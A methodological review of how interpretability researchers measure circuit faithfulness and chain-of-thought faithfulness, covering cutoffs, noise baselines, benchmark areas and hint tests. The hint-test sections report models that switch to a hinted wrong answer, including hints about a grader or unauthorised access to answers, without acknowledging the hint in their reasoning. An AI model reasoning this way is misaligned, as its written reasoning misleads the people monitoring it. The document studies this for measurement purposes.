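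The paper gives two descriptions of where the filler went, and the meaning of the gap depends on which is right. One says the filler replaced the removed second half of the reasoning, and the other says it replaced the entire span. If it replaced the entire span, the gap reflects the content of the first half. If it replaced only the second half, both versions contained the same real reasoning, and the gap would show only that adding filler does more harm than leaving the text out.

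The difference between raw and controlled rates also matters for training. Mendi and Bent trained some models with a bonus for decisions that changed when the reasoning was cut short. A model can earn this bonus by relying on whether a reasoning passage is present, without using its content. In three training runs with the bonus, the filler-controlled gaps were 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all below the untrained model's 12.6. Three runs that rewarded only correct decisions gave gaps of 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. Each gap was significant across test items, including the negative one, so a significant result from a single run is weak evidence about the training method.

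In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B on prompts with two questions, then deleted its reasoning about the first question. Accuracy on the second question fell from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing the deleted reasoning with a single random token fully restored accuracy, so the model needed some token in that position but not the reasoning.

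The position of the answer is another part of the format. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the end of the reasoning had an effect of −0.210 on the small model Phi-3-mini. When a neutral placeholder replaced the sentence stating the answer, the effect was +0.020. The model had mostly been reading off the stated answer, which made the end of the text seem important for the computation. The paper recommends rerunning corruption tests without that sentence, and first checking that the model does significantly better with its reasoning than with the question alone. If it doesn't, the model may be bypassing the reasoning, and the effects of corrupting parts of it can't be interpreted.

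### Empty text, filler and unrelated reasoning

As with circuits, each replacement value removes the original content but also does something else.

| Replacement | Form of the reasoning | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lost | The model may switch modes, or reason in its answer instead |
| Dots, numbers or word lists | Length kept, sentences lost | May break the answer format or help the model compute |
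| Reasoning about another question | Kept | Brings in another question's facts and answer |

Deleting the reasoning is the most obvious baseline, but the model may still reason elsewhere in its output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) shows a model with its reasoning mode off working through a step of an algebra problem in its ordinary answer. The paper proposes an Empty-Thinking Rate, the share of outputs that contain only the answer. An experimenter who uses empty text as a baseline could report this rate, since a model that moves its reasoning elsewhere will seem not to need the reasoning that was deleted.

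Filler gives the experimenter more control over the model's input, but it can change the accuracy of newer models. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from dots. Baherwani and colleagues had 13 later models answer arithmetic problems immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 written before the answer. The numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with several steps. GPT-5.2's accuracy on multiplication fell from 33.2% to 30.9%. The effect also depended on the type of filler and on the worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that lowered multiplication accuracy most when the prompt had no examples raised it most when the prompt had ten.

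These gains need not come from hidden calculation. In one test without examples, filler helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication even when the filler tokens had no access to the question. Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reasoning it replaces. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 91% to nearly zero, and the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers. An answer-change test with this filler would show almost total dependence on the reasoning, and one with helpful filler would understate that dependence.

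A filler baseline can still be informative when the model is also given real reasoning of the same length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) rewrote models' reasoning in short and wordy versions with the same steps, and masked the numbers so the models couldn't copy the answer. The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On arithmetic tasks, the gain was larger when every number was masked, and filler of the same length produced no gain. This is good evidence that extra length alone didn't cause the improvement.

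Reasoning borrowed from another question would keep the usual structure but bring in false information, as a resampled activation does. Suppose the borrowed text ends by naming an option and the model copies it. If all four letters are equally common, the answer changes 75% of the time, even if the model used its original reasoning only to copy the last letter. The experimenter should at least remove the sentence that names the answer.

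Even sensible text is unusual for a model that didn't write it. Wang and Reid checked 335 wordy rewrites with a procedure that accepts or rejects tokens according to the tested model's own probabilities, and it rejected the first token of every rewrite. They therefore ran a second experiment without rewrites. They sampled each model many times on the same question and paired short and long texts that followed the same plan. For most models trained to reason, the longer text made almost no difference to accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, with a pooled effect of −0.5 points. This method can't show what happens when the reasoning is missing, but it avoids the damage caused by inserting text the model didn't write.

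I would be wary of any result that appears with only one of these replacements.

### Sampling noise

Because models usually sample their tokens, the same prompt can lead to different answers. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) show how much this can matter. They gave two models mathematics problems and repeated the ones each model got wrong, adding a hint such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was the right answer. If the model then gave that answer without mentioning the hint, they kept the case as unfaithful reasoning. This produced 185 cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 70 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

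Angdembay and colleagues ran Llama again on its 185 problems without the hint, and it solved 59% of them. Many of its first wrong answers had therefore been due to chance, and the model might have found the right ones without help. To address this, they built a stricter subset of problems that the model also got wrong on two further runs without the hint. Only 47 of Llama's problems and 20 of Qwen's remained.

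The 59% is not the share of flips that happened by chance, because Angdembay and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved with the hint, which favours problems it can solve anyway. To estimate the hint's effect, one would rerun every problem the model first got wrong, once with the hint and once without. If 60 of 100 such problems flipped with the hint and 35 without it, the hint would account for a net 25 flips. The stricter subset also contains noise, since a model that solves a problem half the time will fail it twice in a row a quarter of the time.

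The flip rate to expect from noise alone follows from the model's answer distribution. If option *i* has probability p(i), two independent runs both choose it with probability p(i)², so

expected flip rate = 1 − Σ p(i)², where the sum runs over all options i.

If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two independent runs agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 and differ with probability 0.46. An answer-change rate of 46% on such questions would be no evidence that an intervention had any effect. With two answers at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rate is 18%. The experimenter has to compute this rate for each question and then average. If a model is certain on half its questions and split evenly between two options on the rest, the average is 25%.

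Simply subtracting this rate from the observed one can go wrong, because an intervention may make a model more certain. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 before the intervention and 1 and 0 after it. The answers differ 40% of the time, less than the 48% expected from two runs before the intervention, although the distribution has clearly changed. Subtracting the average of the expected rates before and after solves this. If q(i) are the probabilities after the intervention, the result is

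(1 − Σ p(i)q(i)) − ½[(1 − Σ p(i)²) + (1 − Σ q(i)²)] = ½ Σ (p(i) − q(i))²

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the example it is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The price is that the experimenter has to rerun the model under both conditions.

*Thought Branches* (2025) resamples a model at different points of its reasoning to find where a hint changes the distribution of answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measures how often different continuations of the same text lead to different outcomes, which it calls continuation variance. It also reports that between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same safety label when the model was allowed to think first. Whether the changes in the other 3% to 30% mean anything depends on how many labels would change on a rerun.

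Many hint tests use a single run per condition. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 models 498 questions once without a hint and reused those answers as the baseline for six types of hint. Young set the temperature to 0, which removes most sampling noise by making a model choose its most likely token. But an irrelevant change to the prompt can still change an answer, and an unusual baseline answer affects all six comparisons.

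Young's results allow a rough estimate of this background. One type of hint only reordered the options to put the targeted wrong answer first. It led to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, which includes any real effect of the order. A hint claiming that the model had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation led to that answer in 650 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of them. If 186 of these 650 were background changes with nothing to acknowledge, the acknowledgment rate among the others would be about 50%. Even a small background can therefore matter when a hint rarely works. An irrelevant sentence of the same length as the hint would be a better control, because reordering options isn't the same as adding a sentence.

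### A zero point and a ceiling

A chain-of-thought score needs counterparts to the empty circuit and the full model. Let A be the share of answers that match the original ones. Then the share of the original behaviour that a partial chain of thought preserves is

f = (A(partial reasoning) − A(content-free replacement)) / (A(rerun with full reasoning) − A(content-free replacement))

In the experiment by Mendi and Bent, A was 0.723 with half the reasoning and 0.597 with filler. If reruns always gave the same decision, half the reasoning would preserve 0.126 / 0.403, or 31%, of what filler destroys. If reruns agreed only 90% of the time, it would be 0.126 / 0.303, or 42%. (This assumes that the filler replaced all of the reasoning.)

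None of the published chain-of-thought measures described so far has both points:

| Measure | Measured zero point | Measured ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-change rate, Lanham and colleagues | None | None, since it assumes that reruns agree |
| Normalised same-answer rate, Bentham and colleagues | Agreement from letter habits and chance | None, and the maximum varies with N |
| Filler-controlled gap, Mendi and Bent | Neutral filler | None |
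| Loss of logit difference, Ye and colleagues | None | Margin with intact reasoning |

Bentham and colleagues came close to a normalized score, because they also recorded how often a model without reasoning picks the same option by content after a shuffle. This rate could serve as the ceiling for their version with different option orders, where letter habits alone give 25% agreement on four-option questions. Subtracting 25% from both the observed agreement and the ceiling, then dividing the first result by the second, would give a score with a fixed range in ordinary cases. For the smallest Pythia model, the ceiling would be about 25% and the denominator close to zero, so that model should be left out.

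## Cutoffs for accepting a circuit

To accept or reject a circuit, a researcher has to decide how high its faithfulness score must be. By then the researcher has usually set two other cutoffs, one for which components enter the circuit and one for how many it may have. Researchers tend to call all three "thresholds", although they serve different purposes.

### Importance, size and faithfulness

Most automatic searches give every edge an importance score and keep the edges with the highest scores. That leaves three cutoffs to choose from:

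- The importance cutoff is the score an edge needs to enter the circuit.
- The size cutoff is the number or share of edges the circuit may have.
- The acceptance cutoff is the faithfulness at which the researcher calls the circuit faithful.

For a fixed ranking of edges, setting a cutoff on importance, circuit size or faithfulness normally determines the circuit. Suppose the edges with importance above 0.01 number 800 and together recover 87% of the model's logit difference. Taking the top 800 edges, or the smallest circuit that recovers 87%, would give the same circuit. The choice of cutoff matters when it is applied to a second model or task. With a fixed size, faithfulness can vary; with a fixed faithfulness, size can vary; and with a fixed importance cutoff, both can.

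Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that the developers of the ACDC search algorithm simply tried a range of values for its importance cutoff. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives more of a reason for its choice. For each model, it looks for cutoffs where no alternative gives both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, and picks one of these using a control set of prompts. It then applies that cutoff to all five of its prompt sets, so that separate tuning cannot explain differences between the circuits. Moving to the next cutoff up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so any statement about the number of edges depends on the cutoff. The same move changed the paper's measure of how well circuits transfer between prompt sets by at most 5.5 percentage points, so its conclusions about transfer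 hardly depend on the cutoff.

Other researchers set the cutoff first and then look for the smallest circuit that meets it. *GKnow* (2026), which studies how models handle gender, requires the circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's performance. The search grows the circuit in steps of 10,000 edges, so the result may have almost 10,000 more edges than it needs. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, that excess is less than 1% of all edges.

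*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much can depend on the acceptance cutoff. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, in which small perturbations of the input make the model's task harder. The table gives the number of edges each model needed for indirect object identification.

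| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The model with ordinary training has the smaller circuit at a cutoff of 70%, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the adversarially trained model's. Elimadi accepts a circuit only at 85% or above, because a smaller share doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough, and concludes that the adversarially trained model never needs more edges in that range. That justifies having a minimum, but it would justify 80% or 90% equally well.

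The result at the high end is fairly solid. It held for all four adversarially trained models that met the study's robustness criteria, and for another pair of models trained on different text. The order at 70% was less stable, since in that other pair the adversarially trained model was the one that needed only 512 edges. Elimadi also tested sizes that roughly double at each step, so two models tied at 1,000 edges can differ nearly twofold in the number they need. Above 85% to 90%, the curve for ordinary training is almost flat, so a change of a few points in the score can move the point where it crosses a cutoff by thousands of edges.

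### An 87% circuit at two cutoffs

The hand-built circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, so it passes at a cutoff of 80% and fails at 90%. Two researchers who tested this circuit and got the same score would disagree about whether it was faithful if they used these different cutoffs, and a reader who saw only their verdicts would not know that the scores matched.

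Sampling noise adds to the problem. The noise floors that Rai and colleagues measured correspond to a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a typical ratio, and about 3.5 for the noisiest prompts in this task. If the errors are bell-shaped, a circuit passes a 90% cutoff on a new set of prompts with these probabilities:

| True ratio | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 3.5 points |
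|---|---|---|
| 87% | 7% | 20% |
| 91% | 69% | 61% |
| 93% | 93% | 80% |

A circuit with a true ratio of 91% should pass a 90% cutoff, but with the smaller error it passes on both of two separate test sets only 48% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 90%, a researcher would need to measure at least 93.3% with the smaller error or 95.8% with the larger one.

A circuit chosen as the smallest to pass a cutoff is more likely to fail when the test is repeated. A search that tries progressively larger circuits stops at the first one that passes, which may have done so partly by luck. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that starts with the full model and removes components until it can remove no more without violating a yes-or-no faithfulness condition. If that condition were a measured ratio of at least 90%, the final circuit would usually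 score just above 90%, where a repeat is most likely to fail. The remedy is to score the chosen circuit again on prompts the search did not use.

A minimum also lets through circuits that overshoot, such as one with a ratio of 150%.

### Areas under and around the faithfulness curve

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare search methods in the MIB benchmark without the result depending on an importance cutoff. They therefore have each method produce circuits of many sizes and compute two areas from the faithfulness ratio f:

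CPR = ∫ f(C(k)) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C(k))| dk, for k from 0 to 1

C(k) is the circuit with a share k of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at f = 1, and 0 is best. To estimate these areas, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and connect the points with straight lines.

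A curve with five points is enough to see how this works.

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance of f from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each strip contributes its width times the average of its two heights:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17

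The CPR of 0.99 combines small circuits that fall short of the full model's performance with large ones that exceed it, so it doesn't indicate a near-perfect match. Both deviations increase CMD.

The example also shows that small circuits have little influence on either area. More than half of the CPR comes from circuits with at least 50% of the edges, which are too large to study by hand. If the circuit with 10% of the edges recovered nothing, CPR would fall only from 0.99 to 0.93. This weighting toward large circuits also explains why random circuits have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to half of the edges, and everything with all of them, gets a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25, because recovery is interpolated along a straight line between the last two points, where no circuits were tested.

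Changing the axis can reverse a comparison. Elimadi also reports areas under the curve, and they favour ordinary training by 0.87 to 0.60. These areas must give small circuits more weight, probably through a logarithmic axis, because on an ordinary axis a curve that stays above 95% from 2,000 of 32,491 edges onwards would have an area of at least 0.89. Using areas replaces the choice of a cutoff with a choice of how much weight to give each circuit size. Areas rate search methods rather than individual circuits, so a researcher who wants to publish a single circuit still has to choose a cutoff.

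Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that a method gets a worse CMD for correctly detecting a component with a negative effect. For this measure, the benchmark ranks edges by the absolute value of their importance, so an edge that strongly lowers the right answer's logit enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's score.

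Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, with helpful components contributing 6 and harmful ones −2, and the empty circuit scores 0. A circuit with helpful components worth 4 and no harmful ones scores 4, so its ratio to the full model is 1. Adding all the harmful components lowers the score to 2 and the ratio to 0.5. The larger circuit includes more of what the model does, but the smaller one does better on CMD.

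Mueller and colleagues keep both measures because CPR is for finding components that help with a task, while CMD is for explaining the whole algorithm, including its harmful parts. CPR doesn't suit the second purpose because a method scores higher the longer it leaves harmful components out. The method that Edin and colleagues propose reaches a CPR of 3.54 for Gemma-2 on indirect object identification. Its circuits recover about three and a half times the full model's preference on average across sizes, so they perform the task well but describe the model poorly. The penalty for including harmful components also shrinks as the circuit grows and takes in the remaining helpful ones.

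The two areas also differ in how well they separate good methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. It lists eight methods with a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, and their CPR values range from 1.20 to 2.43.

### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

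Shi and colleagues replace the fixed score with statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data make it very unlikely. They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two are from the Tracr models, whose mechanisms are known exactly. The other four are for indirect object identification, Greater-Than, Python documentation and induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

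Three of the tests check for an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the model on about half of the prompts, which Shi and colleagues take to mean between 40% and 60%. A circuit passes if the data don't contradict this.
- Independence. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores. Again, a circuit passes if the data don't contradict it.
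- Minimality. For each edge, Shi and colleagues measure how much its removal changes the circuit's score. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the added edges. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge matters more than 90% of such additions. If the data contradict this for any edge, the circuit has unnecessary edges and fails.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
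|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results are a useful check on the tests, because Tracr circuits are correct by construction and should pass. Both circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, and the two that do better come from much smaller models.

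A reader can't tell from a failed test how bad a circuit is. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail the equivalence test decisively, because it would never outscore the model. Yet if the model's average logit difference were 3.56, the circuit would recover 99.7% of the model's preference. A circuit whose logit difference was 3 above the model's on half the prompts and 3 below on the other half would pass.

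Whether a circuit passes also depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 70% of prompts. It passes with 20 prompts, because 14 wins are compatible with a true rate of 60% (p = 0.25), but fails with 1,000, because 700 wins are not. A researcher can therefore help a circuit pass by testing it on fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

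The minimality test has a similar weakness. The documentation circuit passed, even though Shi and colleagues could remove some of its edges without affecting its faithfulness. The randomly added edges had effects of almost exactly zero, so a tiny effect was enough for an edge to count as necessary. For the circuits that failed, Shi and colleagues also measured the share of edges they could remove, which is more informative than the verdict. It was about 20% for indirect object identification and about half for Greater-Than.

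Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit matches the model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. The null hypothesis is that it does not, so here a significant result supports the circuit. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, and a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the usual 5% significance level. The circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

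A circuit can beat random circuits that contain nearly the whole model without being very good itself, because random deletion is very destructive. If a task needs 100 particular edges and each edge survives with a probability of 0.9, all 100 survive about three times in 100,000. Shi and colleagues build their random circuits from whole paths, so this figure doesn't apply to them, but the reason is the same. A circuit that recovers 10% of the behaviour would also easily beat random circuits of its own size if they recover 1%. Every circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat all 100 of its random counterparts. Such a comparison rules out circuits that are no better than chance, but it doesn't help to choose among those that remain.

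A circuit passes the last test if removing it does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole model. With paired corrupted prompts, ablating the circuit for indirect object identification or Greater-Than oddly did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues inserted zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

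Shi and colleagues suggest that the minimality test could also set the importance cutoff, since it gives a criterion for when an edge matters. The cutoff would then be based on a comparison with random edges, although the researcher would still have to choose the 90% and the 5%.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the cutoff along with six other choices. Its motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit could serve as evidence only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion. The seven choices were the search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, measure, cutoff, prompt wording and random seed, and Mahale took the options for each from published code. Combining them gave 18,480 specifications for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification.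 One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840.

In each specification, a threshold rule determined the circuit's size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. In 52.3% of cases, no circuit satisfied the rule. This share varied greatly across the four measures, which include comprehensiveness (the damage from removing the circuit) and sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone).

| Measure | Specifications that produced a circuit | Discarded |
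|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

A researcher would almost always have found an acceptable circuit using comprehensiveness, but less than a quarter of the time using sufficiency. The rule adjusts to the measure, but Mahale gives neither its formula nor its levels, so it is unclear how much of this gap a better adjustment would remove. More than half of the surviving circuits were found using comprehensiveness.

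A fixed program then turned each of the 7,561 surviving circuits into a claim about where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour is distributed over many components, mostly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Two randomly chosen specifications led to different claims 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum possible rate of 88.9% for nine claims.

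Fixing one choice lowered the flip rate only a little. The rate was still 59.4% with the measure fixed, 70.1% with the ablation method fixed, 70.7% with the threshold fixed, and 73.1% with the seed fixed, which decides which prompts the search uses. Holding the circuit's size constant lowered the rate the most, to 27.5%. But the threshold rule determines the size, so analysts could agree on a size only by giving up that rule.

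Mahale also computed the flip rate for random circuits. Over all sizes together, random circuits looked more stable than discovered ones, with a rate of 67.7%. This is an artefact of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs and so always leads to the same claim. At equal size, the average flip rate was 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for discovered ones, so the searches do better than random selection on average. However, discovered circuits were more stable up to 200 edges but less stable from 500 to 2,000. At 1,000 edges they flipped on 51% of pairs, while random circuits never flipped.

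A third of the surviving specifications selected a circuit of ten edges, and these circuits account for about 87% of the flips that remain when circuits of equal size are compared. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between two names gives 50%, so the smallest circuits probably can't do the task at all. Much of the measured instability may therefore be disagreement among circuits that a sensible acceptance cutoff would have rejected. A flip rate for accurate circuits alone would be more informative. It would not be zero, because circuits with 2,000 edges flipped on 57% of pairs, although all those with 5,000 or more led to the same claim.

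The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. The study uses only the analyses available in one software library, which lacks optimal ablation.

### A rule that accepts evidence by agreement

Mahale proposes a rule for when such a claim is fit to file with a regulator. Let π be the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim. The claim is acceptable at tolerance α if

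π ≥ 1 − α

Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, so the most common claim needs a share of at least 95%, 90% or 80% to pass. Its share was 41.1%, which fails all three. With this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct, but the rule is another cutoff, and several choices affect the result.

The share of analyses that agree depends on how detailed the claim is. Mahale's simplest claim, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9%. A claim so vague that every circuit supports it would reach 100% and pass at any tolerance. The share also depends on which analyses count as defensible. An applicant could raise it by listing many variants that are known to agree, even if each has a published precedent. Mahale requires the applicant to declare and justify the list, which would expose this but not prevent it.

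Discarded specifications don't count towards π. If they did, "no acceptable circuit" would be the most common outcome at 52.3%, and the share of the most common claim would fall from 41.1% to 19.6%. The protocol asks applicants to report the discard rate, but a high rate doesn't lead to rejection.

Mahale's two main cutoffs also conflict, because a claim can be acceptable under the loosest tolerance and still count as unstable. The study counts a claim as unstable if the flip rate is above 20%. The loosest tolerance accepts π = 80%, but the flip rate is then between 32% and 36%, depending on how the other claims divide the remaining 20%. For a flip rate of 20% or less, π would have to be at least 89%.

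All the analyses could agree and still share the same error, so the rule works better as a necessary condition than as proof that a claim is true. Failing it is a good reason not to rely on a claim, and at 41.1% that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact tolerance.

### Agreement across many runs

Other researchers use agreement to build the circuit. One entry in the 2025 competition resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may bring the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's.

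*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the idea to the importance cutoff. The method builds one graph of the influences between a model's internal features on a prompt, prunes it under several settings, and calculates the share of settings in which each edge survives. Edges that survive in every setting form the consensus circuit. Parekh labels the other edges "contingent" if they survive in at least half the settings and "noise" if they don't.

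If the settings are nested, so that each one keeps everything the next stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the strictest circuit. To avoid this, Parekh combines a strict cutoff for nodes with a loose one for edges, and vice versa. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. On 44 of 50 prompts, though, the best single setting retained more of the total influence than the consensus did. Nobody knows in advance which setting will be best, so the consensus is a reasonable compromise.

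The user now has to choose the family of settings, the number of settings and the required level of agreement, instead of a single cutoff. The number matters because an edge is less likely to survive every run when there are more runs. If an edge had an independent 95% chance of surviving each run, it would survive all of 9 runs 63% of the time, and all of 25 runs 28% of the time. Parekh notes that the method gives no formal guarantee about its error rate.

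Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do provide a guarantee, for changes to the prompts. They randomly delete some of the prompts, run the search on those that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a component is in the circuit in more than a share τ of the runs, it is certified in. If it is absent that often, it is certified out, and otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

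r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Covering 59 changes at the same τ requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which is feasible only with a large data set.

For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best setting, so the reduction may be smaller for a user who has to choose them in advance. The method adds four parameters: p, τ, the number of runs and the confidence level. The underlying search still needs a size cutoff.

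The certificate covers stability, which is different from faithfulness. A search that returned the same ten edges for any set of prompts would receive the certificate, even if those edges had nothing to do with the task. The certificate also doesn't cover a change of measure or ablation method. In Mahale's experiment, the choice of measure affected the claims far more than the choice of prompts or threshold did, and Parekh's consensus doesn't protect against a change of measure either.

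## Yes-or-no judgements about chains of thought

Researchers who test chains of thought also turn their measurements into yes-or-no judgements, but the cutoff is often defined by a judge's instructions rather than a number. In the hint test, for example, a judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it mentions that a hint influenced the answer. Other tests set a numerical cutoff for a probability, word overlap, or how often removing a step changes the answer.

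### The hint test

In *Lie to Me*, Young gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with four options. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random as the target, and then went through four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to the target.
3. Keep the case if the answer changed and the new answer is the target.
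4. Have a judge read the reasoning from the second run and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of kept cases in which the judge answers yes. Suppose a model answers A to a chemistry question whose target is C, then switches to C when it is told that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is C. If its reasoning discusses only chemistry, a reader can't tell why the answer changed. If the model had switched to B, Young would have dropped the case, whatever the reasoning said about the professor.

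Four other hints were also text: a claim that the model had chosen the target in an earlier conversation, metadata tags listing the target as the answer key, a claim that an automated grader expected the target, and a claim that someone had found it through unauthorised access to the answers.

### Which cases count

The kept cases are not a random sample of questions, because they include only those where the hint moved the answer to the target. Averaged over the hint types, this happened in 20.2% of runs for MiniMax-M2.5 and 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The rate for a model that rarely follows hints is therefore based on the few hints that changed its answer.

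A model's combined acknowledgement rate depends on the mix of hints, because acknowledgement varies so much between them. According to one judge, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of kept cases and the professor hint in 24.2%. If three quarters of its kept cases came from the grader hint and the rest from the professor hint, its combined rate would be 78%. With the proportions reversed it would be 42%, even though its rate for each hint had not changed. The overall rate for all models also depends on the mix. That judge found acknowledgement in 69.7% of all kept cases, but the average is 63.3% if each of the five hint types counts equally.

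The choice of target also affects which cases remain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, chose the target from all options except the model's first answer. If that first answer was wrong, the hint could point to the right one, and reasoning that never mentions the hint might then be a real correction. The number of cases kept also varied with the type of hint. On 2,376 easy science questions, the small model gemma-3-4b switched to the target 2,282 times when metadata tags named it and 69 times when black squares marked it. A rate based on those 69 cases describes 3% of the questions, and some of the switches may be noise that a rerun would also have produced.

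### Three judges on the same answers

To find out how much the judge matters, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judges to the same 10,276 kept cases from the 12 models:

- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline accepted everything the keyword search accepted and sent the rest to three language models, which decided by majority vote. Its rate was 82.6%.
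- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that judged every case itself, gave 69.7%.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depended on the hint:

| Hint | Kept cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only the pipeline says yes | Only Sonnet says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata tags | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
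| Automated grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

(The table leaves out the keyword search because Young's rates for it by hint type average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%.)

For the professor hint, which tests for sycophancy, the gap is 43.4 percentage points. The two judges agreed on 56.5% of these cases, but they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, given how often each said yes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.06.

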